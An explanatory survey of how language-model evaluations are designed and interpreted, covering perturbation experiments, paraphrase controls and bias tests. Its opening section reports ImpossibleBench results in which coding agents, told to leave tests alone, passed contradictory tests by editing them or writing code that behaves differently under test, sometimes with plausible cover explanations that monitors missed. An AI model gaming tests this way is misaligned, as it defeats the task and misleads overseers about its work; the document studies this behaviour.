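A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. It often works with unit tests, short programs that check whether code produces the expected results. The tests are meant to check that the code follows the written instructions, but an agent can make passing them its goal instead of following the instructions. On ordinary tasks, code written either way can pass, so passing doesn't show which approach the agent took.

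*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separated the two by altering the tests so that they contradict the instructions. It used 349 repair tasks from real software projects (SWE-bench) and 103 difficult programming problems (LiveCodeBench), each with two altered versions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, for example requiring a function to return 5 where the instructions imply 4. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds one that requires a different result for the same input.

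Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the repair tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on both the original correct solution and the unrepaired code. They discarded any altered tests that either one passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not check the programming problems this way because those problems have no standard solutions.

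The agents could read and change the tests, but were instructed to leave them unchanged and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore shows that the agent satisfied the tests rather than the instructions, so the ideal score is 0%. Agents passed by changing the tests or by writing code that behaved differently when tested.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. On the conflicting repair tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current agents.

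On the one-off tasks, an agent might innocently take the changed result as a correction to the instructions, as a programmer might if a colleague had updated the tests. The conflicting tasks largely rule out this explanation, because no ordinary function can return two different results for the same input. GPT-5's 54% on the conflicting tasks is therefore stronger evidence than its 76% on the one-off tasks.

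Pass rates also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions, so they are not a fixed property of the model. On the conflicting programming problems, GPT-5 passed more than 85% when the prompt told it only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but 1% when the prompt also told it to stop and report any faulty test. On the conflicting repair tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to end the task by asking for human help reduced its pass rate from 54% to 9%.

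Like a minimal pair, ImpossibleBench uses a small edit to separate two rules that agree on the original task. But in a minimal pair both items have a correct answer, and the model must get both right. An altered task has no legitimate solution that passes the tests, so an agent that cannot program at all also gets the ideal score of 0%. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report each model's results on the original tasks. A score closer to contrast consistency would count the tasks where the agent passes the original tests honestly and reports the contradiction in the altered ones.

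Every pass on an altered task breaks the instructions, so the passes can also be used to test other ways of detecting this behaviour. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to look for violations in records of the agents' work. The models detected 86 to 89% of the violations on the programming problems but only 42 to 65% on the repair tasks. In some of the missed cases, the agent had given a plausible reason for its code, such as compatibility with older software.

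## Experiments with random and meaning-preserving perturbations

Perturbation experiments start from an edit that software can make in bulk, such as a typo or a shuffled sentence, rather than from a suspected cue, as paired tests do. Researchers work out afterwards what the changed answers mean, which depends on the type of edit.

| Edit | Correct answer | If the model's answer changes | If it does not change |
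|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | nearly always the same | the model misread a word, or the typo damaged a cue | the model recognised the word, or ignores it |
| Deleted words | may change or become unclear | the model needed those words, as evidence or as a cue | a cue survived, or the model already knew the answer |
| Shuffled words | may become unclear | the model uses word order | the model relies on which words are present |
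| Paraphrase | the same, if accurate | the model depends on the wording, or the paraphrase altered the meaning | the model may be sound, or the cue may have survived |
| Changed names | the same | a name was a cue, or the model had memorised the original | the model may be sound, or rely on another cue |
| Changed numbers | usually different | the model recalculated, rightly or wrongly | the model may have repeated a memorised answer |

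### Removing and shuffling words

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed whole classes of words from natural language inference items and, in other runs, shuffled the words. They tested eight large language models and several smaller models trained on the task, including RoBERTa, on MultiNLI and a harder dataset, ANLI. ANLI has fewer easy cues because its annotators tried to write hypotheses that fooled strong models.

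Their main measure is the share of above-chance performance that a system keeps:

R = 100 × (accuracy after the edit − chance) / (accuracy before the edit − chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and 72.8% with the nouns removed. Chance accuracy is 33.3%, so it kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%. The table gives R for eight of the systems.

| System | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, shuffled | ANLI, shuffled |
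|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | – | – |

With no nouns in the text, every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. The larger of the two OLMo models, which had the same training data, was barely more robust than the smaller. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both datasets, but it answered just 400 items per task.

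The results of shuffling a sentence's words must be interpreted task by task. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, shuffling cut RoBERTa's score from 58.8 to 1.7 (zero is chance). A sound model's score should fall in this way, because a shuffled sentence no longer has the original's grammar. On STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, RoBERTa's score fell only from 89.9 to 85.2. Sentences with similar words usually have similar meanings, so a model can do well on STS-B without using word order.

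### How a shift towards one answer distorts accuracy

A model may default to one answer when its input is damaged. When nouns were removed from MultiNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, up from 52% on the intact items. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance, but its answer scores showed that it could still tell many of the items apart.

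Suppose a model scores "contradiction" one point above "entailment" when the correct answer is entailment, and three points above it when the correct answer is contradiction. The model always answers "contradiction", so it gets 50% of a balanced test right. Subtracting the average gap of two points from each gap leaves −1 for the entailments and +1 for the contradictions, which makes every answer correct.

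Talman and Chatzikyriakidis call the accuracy after such a correction centred accuracy. For each type of edit, they subtract each answer's average score over all items and then choose the answer with the highest remaining score, which doesn't require the correct labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its above-chance performance with centring and 22% without it.

Centring requires answer scores, which Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not provide, so their figures in the table may be too low. It also spreads the answers more evenly, which could reduce accuracy on a test where one answer is correct much more often than the others.

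### Shortcuts or memorisation?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether models do better on damaged MultiNLI items because they saw the originals in training. They searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for passages from MultiNLI and ANLI. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MultiNLI's, the opposite of what memorisation would predict. They also made 80 comparisons between items with and without a matching premise in that data. Only seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

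They also trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone and called the items it got right "easy". OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the others when they removed the nouns, and 18.1 points less when they removed the premise. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, but the other models mostly did not. Without nouns, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points *more* on the easy items.

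The strongest evidence against memorisation comes from 368 new items, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote most of the hypotheses, 168 in the style of MultiNLI and 148 under instructions that ruled out known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items pair old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences. Volunteers labelled all the items without seeing the intended answers, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those where the labels agreed.

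| Share of above-chance performance kept | MultiNLI style | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items, which they cannot have memorised. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes function words and negations, including "not", reversed the pattern in all seven models tested that way.

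Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the robustness comes from shortcuts. The case against memorisation is strong, but the reversal alone does not prove that the models use a shortcut. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" contradicts the hypothesis "The dogs are not moving". Keeping only nouns and verbs leaves "dogs are running field" and "dogs are moving", so the correct answer becomes entailment. A sound model would give that answer and be marked wrong. This should happen more often on the MultiNLI-style items, because 39% of their contradictions contain a negation, while none of the contradictions in the cue-free items do.

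Removing the nouns instead leaves "Two are running through a" and "The are not moving", which a sound model could still recognise as a contradiction. Without nouns, models lost 11 to 28 points less on the MultiNLI-style items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, which is better evidence for shortcuts. It is still indirect, since the classifier's cues can also be real evidence. The comparison between styles is also imperfect because the cue-free hypotheses are longer and most items were labelled by only one volunteer.

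The result required choosing which words to remove and comparing two sets of items written for the purpose. Deleting words at random would have mixed two edits with opposite effects. The wording of the items also mattered, because models can score well on damaged input without using a shortcut. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passage. The questions contain few usable cues, so the models had most likely already learned the answers.

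### Typos and model judges

A shift in answers matters particularly when a language model judges other texts. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested this case with 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. The judge decides whether the response points to one employee, the other or neither.

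They then added typos to about 30% of the words, skipping words of one or two letters, and compared each judge's verdicts on the clean and noisy versions.

| Judge | Flip rate | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

The remaining flips were from one person to the other. Llama called about 2,110 of the clean responses neutral and 1,710 not neutral, so a shortage of verdicts that could move towards neutral does not explain its imbalance. It changed 11% of its neutral verdicts and 0.1% of the others. Anyone who used it to compare bias in edited articles and hasty forum posts would find more bias in the posts even if their content were the same. For GPT-5.4, the difference between the two directions is too small to distinguish from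 chance.

The 3,822 items come from only 42 questions with different pairs of names, so a few odd questions could have produced the effect. Ryu and colleagues checked this with a mixture of typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation. For Llama, flips away from neutral outnumbered flips toward it on 41 of the 42 questions and equalled them on the other. When they repeated the noise with other random seeds, there were between 253 and 288 flips away from neutral.

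Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole text to reach a neutral verdict but can name someone from a surviving fragment. A general shift away from the answer "neither" would produce the same counts. Centred scores could help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment recorded only the judges' final verdicts. "Bias" is also a strong word for what they measured. They did not check whether the judge chose the person the stereotype would target, or have people confirm that the noisy texts kept their meaning.

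### Paraphrases and the scoring method

Paraphrasing a question avoids damaging the text but can still change its meaning. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. The ranking of the 34 models they tested stayed fairly stable, but the models' scores fell significantly.

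Scores may have dropped because models had seen the original wording in training, or because some paraphrases were inaccurate, which would lower the score of any model that understood the originals. The study includes models that could not have shown a drop. Four of the weakest have identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as they would if each always chose the same option.

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared scoring methods using 12 differently worded instructions for each benchmark. A common method for multiple-choice questions ignores the model's written answer and takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on the science test ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instruction, with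 a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

The remedy can also be a program that recognises equivalent expressions. Hua and colleagues used one for mathematics problems, and its scores were about as stable as the model judge's. They also had people check samples of answers, and the human verdicts closely matched the judge's.

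The same human check shows that some of the instability was real. People judged the answers to 73% of the questions to be either right under all 12 instructions or wrong under all of them. The answers to the other 27% switched between right and wrong at least once, as did 48% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Average accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses were roughly equal.

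A strict answer format can also exaggerate the effect of small edits. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of each of 900 questions and limited models' replies to one token, which is a word or part of one. An unrelated word such as "banana" reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 45.9%. A strongly offensive word reduced it to 46.9%, so tone does not explain this model's drop. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

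### Changed names and numbers

Some experiments change the details of a problem but keep its structure. The best known, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. Filling in each template 50 times gave 50 test sets of 100 problems.

Changing only the names left most models close to their original accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Scores also varied from one set to the next, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

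Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalysed the results to estimate how much variation to expect by chance. If a model has probability p of answering any question correctly, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)) points. The table compares this with the observed figures for four of the 25 models.

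| Model | 100 original problems (%) | Average of the 50 sets (%) | Observed standard deviation | Expected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The scores varied less than the simple formula predicts. Ivanova and colleagues think this is probably because every set uses the same 100 templates. Some templates are easy for a model in every version and others are always hard, and neither kind adds to the variation between sets.

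This variation is therefore expected, but it can be used to estimate how often a model gets one version of a problem right and another wrong. If the versions in each set are independent draws, the square of the standard deviation of the number of correct answers equals the sum of p(1 − p) over the templates, where p is the probability that the model solves a random version of a template. For Gemma 2 9B this sum is about 9, an average of 0.09 per template. The probability that the model solves only one of two versions of the same problem is then 2 × 0.09, or 18%. For GPT-4o it is 7%. Some of these differences may be arithmetic slips, which Ivanova and colleagues do not count as failures of reasoning.

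The original accuracy comes from only 100 problems, so Gemma 2 9B's 87% has a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 92%. Its average on the new versions, 79.1%, is just inside that interval. Ivanova and colleagues found no significant difference between the original and new versions for 21 of the 25 models. Three did worse on the new versions, and one, Llama 3 8B, did better.

Two of those four differences are doubtful because the reported scores seem to contain a copying error. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same averages and standard deviations on the new versions for Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned counterpart, although their scores on the originals are 13 points apart. They also list identical figures for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned counterpart, whose scores on the originals are 17 points apart.

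Mirzadeh and colleagues had found significant drops for nearly all the models by comparing the scores on the 50 sets with the original accuracy, which they treated as exact. In a revised version of their paper, they accept that the results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but consider extensive statistical testing beside their main point.

The reanalysis had no results for individual questions, so it could not pair each new version with its original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that lets difficulty vary by template. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change with the original instructions.

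They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the total number of toys is between 100 and 500, while the original problem has 62. Ivanova and colleagues had estimated that smaller ranges would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing that problem's arithmetic correctly from 82.1% to 86.6%. This 4.5-point gain is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for number size, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

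For Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, larger numbers explained little or none of the change. Długosz and colleagues think patterns learned in training are the most likely cause. But the change was no longer significant when they reworded the solved examples in the prompt while keeping the test questions the same, so sensitivity to the prompt's format could also be the cause. All of these models had under 30 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier.

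### Irrelevant details that may be relevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added a detail that should not affect the answer. In one problem, the model must work out how many kiwis Oliver has picked, five of which "were a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted the five. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on such problems, compared with 94.9% on the ordinary versions.

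The argument depends on the added details being irrelevant. The original problems with added details are not public, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones and GPT-5.5 to check them. GPT-5.5 judged the added detail clearly irrelevant in only 117 of 945 problems. It rejected, for example, a note that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which a careful reader might well include in the calculation. On the full set, the drop in accuracy was close to the one reported in 2024. On the 117 problems that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop not significantly different from zero.

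Altered meaning therefore probably explains much of the drop on the new problems. The check may also have removed some valid problems, a known risk when language models check test items. A second checking model kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drop was still not significant. With only 117 problems, the stricter test could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

### Stable accuracy can hide changed answers

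Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, translated logic puzzles into symbols, replaced an operator in each, such as "left of", with its opposite, and used a solver to check whether the correct answer stayed the same. A language model then put the edited statement back into words. These edits are not paraphrases, because they change what a premise says, but they can leave the correct answer unchanged.

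On FOLIO, a set of 117 logic problems, Gemma 3 27B scored 81.2% before the edits and 82.1% after one edit, but its answers to 16% of the edited problems changed between right and wrong. The percentages imply that 68 problems had a suitable edit and that the answers to 11 of those changed, six from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, for a net gain of one. Accuracy also looks stable because Thatikonda and colleagues reused the original result for the 49 problems without an edit.

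They then made single edits that do change the correct answer. On FOLIO, accuracy on these edited problems was 5 to 29 points lower than on the originals, depending on the model. Single edits that kept the correct answer the same changed accuracy by less than 6 points in either direction. When the correct answer had changed, the seven models gave the old one in 16% to 42% of cases. The models may have memorised the old answer or overlooked the edit, but a model that finds the edited problem harder will also sometimes arrive at the old answer. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 23 points, but it gave the old answer in only 16% of cases, so difficulty probably explains a good part of the drop.

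### Sources of noise

An experiment with random or meaning-preserving edits can go wrong in five mostly unrelated ways, and each needs its own check.

- **Missed cues.** Many words contribute little to the answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all articles and other determiners, the four open models lost only 7–9% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, compared with 30–53% without nouns. Random deletion hits both kinds of word, which dilutes the effect of the important ones unless the tester records which words each edit changed.
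- **Altered meaning.** Edits that accidentally change the correct answer lower even a sound model's score. People can relabel a sample of the edited items without seeing the originals, or a solver can check them where the task allows it.
- **Unnatural input.** A model may fail on damaged text because it is unfamiliar, even if enough information remains. RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI without nouns rose from 72.8% to 77.7% when its training data had no nouns either. About a third of the original 15-point drop may therefore be due to unfamiliarity, although the new training could also have taught the model new shortcuts.
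- **Answer bias.** The share of items that receive the most common answer, before and after the edit, shows whether a model has shifted towards one answer. This requires no labels or answer scores. For Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model, the share on MultiNLI rose from 63% to 96% without nouns.
- **Random sampling of outputs.** A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will switch between right and wrong in 48% of pairs of runs, with no edit at all. Mirzadeh and colleagues had most models always choose the likeliest next token, but they could not do so with OpenAI's o1 models, whose answers to the same prompt varied. Running the unedited items twice measures this background rate.

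## Direct comparisons of targeted edits with random or harmless ones

Every targeted edit also rewords the text, so its flip rate has to be compared with the flip rate for paraphrases, which shows how often rewording alone changes a model's answer. Running the unedited items twice measures only how often the answer changes by chance.

Yang and colleagues made this comparison on the medical exam questions mentioned earlier, in which the patient's gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.1% of its answers after a paraphrase and 14.9% when the researchers instead swapped all the gendered words, such as "he" for "she". Chance could easily produce the difference of 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.27), so the result is little evidence that the model uses gender as a cue, although it would have looked like strong evidence without the paraphrases for comparison.

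A larger version with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases (p = 0.04). It may respond to gender, but only the 1.4-point difference between these rates is evidence of that.

### Why a gender swap is a compound treatment

A model gets information about a patient's gender only from the words in the text, which an experimenter can change in many ways, such as turning "28F" into "28M", replacing the pronouns or adding a sentence that states the gender. Each version also alters the text in ways unrelated to gender, for instance by using a rarer word. Yang and colleagues therefore call the gender swap a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that bundles several changes. Advice to exercise more is also a compound treatment, because one patient may take up running and another swimming.

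Bundling the versions would be harmless if they all had the same effect, an assumption statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. This assumption fails for language models because their answers also depend on wording that doesn't change the meaning. "The effect of gender" therefore has no single value, since it varies with the words used to express gender.

An experimenter can specify the edit so narrowly that no relevant variation remains, or try many versions and show that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the average effect of the versions they used and test whether it exceeds the effect of harmless rewording. A positive result therefore applies only to those edits, and they would need to test other versions to show that the effect is general.

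### Matching edits by size and by strength

The comparison is fair only if the harmless edit changes about as much text as the targeted one. Yang and colleagues measure the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original text. They tell the model what share it has changed and let it try again up to 50 times, until the two shares are within 0.5 percentage points. If no attempt succeeds, they keep the closest one that does not exceed the targeted edit's share.

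In one example, a 28-year-old woman asks about an ache in her arms after sneezing. The gender swap changes one of the 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

Matching worked for 98% of the gender edits in their main experiment but often failed for longer edits. When the targeted edit changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases matched it closely enough, and the rest fell short by 27 points on average. If a paraphrase changes too little, the targeted edit can more easily have a larger effect. This weakens positive results for long edits, but it can't explain a finding of no difference.

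*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gives further evidence that the size of an edit matters. Four models judged versions of a transcript about a stock trade that differed only in morally irrelevant details. The study measures the link between a detail and the verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. Small changes, such as the manager's name or the stock symbol, scored 0.11 to 0.16, while changes to the company name or the formatting scored 0.20 to 0.25. Rewording the sentences scored above 0.53, but rewording is also a different kind of edit, so size may not explain the whole gap.

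Two edits of the same size can differ in strength, meaning how much they should affect the answer. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* rates strength from 0 (no reason to change the answer) to 3 (clear support for a different option). Changing "bacon is a meat" to "bacon is a vegetable" alters the meaning a lot, but the edit has little strength if the question does not depend on whether bacon is a meat.

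A language model's ratings of edit strength correlated at 0.89 with a human annotator's on 96 edited questions. A standard numerical measure of difference in meaning correlated at about −0.10, so it was useless for rating edit strength. The language model also rated an existing set of edits to the reasoning that models write before answering. It rated more than half of them weak (0 or 1), and a model that kept its answer after a weak edit was usually right to do so.

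In a test for an irrelevant cue, the targeted edit and the control should change the same amount of text, and both should have a strength of zero. For label-changing edits, matching strength matters more than matching the amount of text.

### Divergence and direction

If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes" and the flip rate records nothing. Two other measures compare the probabilities themselves. With P as the model's probabilities before the edit and Q as those after it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

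KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k)/Q(k)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers k. It has no upper limit, and swapping P and Q changes its value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each set of probabilities with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. A fall in probability from 95% to 85% gives a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.07 and a JSD of 0.02.

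Yang and colleagues calculate each item's divergence under the targeted edit and under the paraphrase, then use a paired test to see whether the targeted edit produces a larger divergence on average. For flip rates, they repeatedly resample the items, keeping each item's two edits together.

All these measures ignore the direction of the change. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no") by 1 on half the items and lowers them by 1 on the other half, while changing the patient from male to female lowers them by 1 on every item. The two edits move the answers equally far, so their divergences can be almost the same. But only the gender swap has a consistent effect, with an average shift of −1 compared with 0 for the paraphrase.

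To detect such a pattern, Yang and colleagues fit a regression:

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the log-odds for item i after the swap minus the log-odds after the harmless edit, dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is noise. The coefficient β estimates how far and in which direction a swap to female moves the answer.

### Four edits to 100 patient descriptions

In 2025, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues concluded from the MedPerturb dataset that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence doctors. Yang and colleagues repeated part of that study with matched paraphrases. They used 100 patient descriptions and three yes/no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, needs to see a clinician, or needs a test or referral. The targeted edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the writing sound uncertain, or made it more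 colourful with exclamations and words like "really".

The 120 tests covered two Llama 3.1 models and five measures. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all were for colourful writing with the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, colourful writing flipped the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. No gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

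The choice of control made a large difference. As an alternative control, Yang and colleagues added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before the original text. Both changes of style had larger effects than this control on several measures. But the style changes typically rewrote more than half of the text, so the comparison did not hold the size of the edit constant. The gender edits did not have larger effects than even this weaker control.

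Another control repeatedly sampled the model's answers to the unchanged prompt. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two for the gender swap, the edit's effect exceeded this variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing on any measure. Part of the gap may come from the two tests using different statistics. Even so, an effect larger than the random variation in a model's outputs may still reflect general sensitivity to wording.

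### Could the method miss real effects?

A method that finds so few effects might be too strict. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?", so the correct answer changed. The model's answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the paraphrase baseline. As a negative control, they kept the question but made the patient one year older. Four of the five measures showed no significant effect on the smaller model. The fifth, KL, had a p-value just below the usual threshold (p = 0.046), which is not surprising across five uncorrected tests.

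The positive control shows that the method detects very large effects, but a real bias would probably be much smaller. Yang and colleagues simulated smaller effects by taking the models' actual log-odds, adding random noise to represent rewording, and adding further noise to represent the targeted edit.

For the smaller model's answers about seeing a clinician, JSD and KL detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate rarely detected them more often than the 5% expected from false alarms. When the targeted edit had no effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average. The simulations may understate the power of the flip rate because they drew one random answer per prompt, whereas the experiment used the majority of three.

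With 100 patient descriptions, even the real flip-rate test can detect only sizeable differences. The difference reaches the corrected threshold only if the gender swap changes at least six answers that the paraphrase does not, and more if the paraphrase changes any that the swap does not. The null results for JSD and KL are more informative, but they do not show that gender has no effect.

Paraphrases can also change the meaning by accident. In a patient description, for example, a small change of wording can make a symptom sound more serious. Such errors raise the paraphrase baseline and can hide a real effect of gender.

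The tests on the patient descriptions also ignored direction, as did a reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark from Tamkin and colleagues. Its 70 scenarios each call for a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a request. Changing the person from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yang and colleagues tested only whether the answers moved further than under a paraphrase, and found no significant excess for this or any of 13 other demographic changes. If the paraphrases moved the answers just as far but in both directions, a consistent shift of 1.00 could still be a real bias. Yang and colleagues did not use the regression here because each profile differs from a single reference profile, so there are no swaps in opposite directions. They could still have run a paired test of the signed changes.

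*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) tested seven models on dilemmas in which a man and a woman propose different decisions. When the man and woman swapped roles, the resulting changes in the models' choices consistently favoured the woman's proposal. The models often generated statements that gender had not influenced their choices, so relying on those statements would have missed many of these changes.

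### A small bias that rarely changes the answer

Yang and colleagues used the regression on biographies of professors and nurses. Two Qwen3 models identified each person's profession, and changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. With 4,472 biographies, the evidence for this shift is very strong. Yet the gender swap changed the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. For the smaller model, on a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

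The bias barely shows in the flip rate because most biographies make the profession obvious. The log-odds have a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 seldom reverses an answer. But if a model is evenly split, the same shift lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The bias hardly affects accuracy on these biographies, but it could matter in a task with many borderline cases.

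A highly significant effect can therefore be small. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) studies models that answer surveys in the role of a described person. It changes one detail at a time, such as gender or education, and divides the average change in the answers by the standard deviation of the changes. This ratio is very large if a model moves every answer by the same tiny amount, so the study also compares each shift with the spread of answers among 263 real people.

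Calculating divergences and log-odds requires the model's answer probabilities, which providers of many commercial models do not supply. For those models, testers must use flip rates or sample many answers to each question. Divergences between first-word probabilities also mean little when the model writes a long answer.

### Doctors as the control

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed up the MedPerturb study with five models and ten physicians. The physicians made more than 7,000 judgements on original and edited patient descriptions. GPT-4o was right slightly more often than the physicians on the originals (91.7% against 90.5%), but colourful writing lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points.

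The edits might have changed the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over all the edits, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' scores were stable largely because the analysis excluded every case where their majority verdict changed. The models' losses are more informative, because they occurred where physicians saw no reason to decide differently.

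This control holds the medical judgement constant but not the amount of rewording, so the models might have lost just as much accuracy after neutral paraphrases of the same length. The results of the two groups are therefore compatible, because models can be more sensitive than doctors to how a case is written without being especially sensitive to gender.

### Names, credentials and framing

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares three kinds of targeted edit with harmless ones. Its framework, ICE-GUARD, has 3,000 short cases from ten areas, including hiring, lending and criminal justice. Demographic edits change names or similar details, such as "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington". Authority edits change the source of a claim, for example from a leading JP Morgan analyst to a retail investor's blog. Framing edits restate a fact, for example changing "95% of patients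 survived" to "5% of patients died".

The noise baseline was 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or one synonym, and about 5% of the answers flipped. The table shows average flip rates for 11 models, with and without finance, the area with the highest rates.

| Edit | All ten areas | Without finance | Finance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 5.8% | 3.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 5.0% | 3.3% | 20.4% |
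| Demographic | 2.2% | 1.9% | 4.7% |

The averages for authority and framing bias are hardly distinguishable from noise, although Basu and Chakraborty conclude that both are much more common than demographic bias. A rate of 5% in 300 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%, which includes both averages. Without finance, all three averages are below the baseline.

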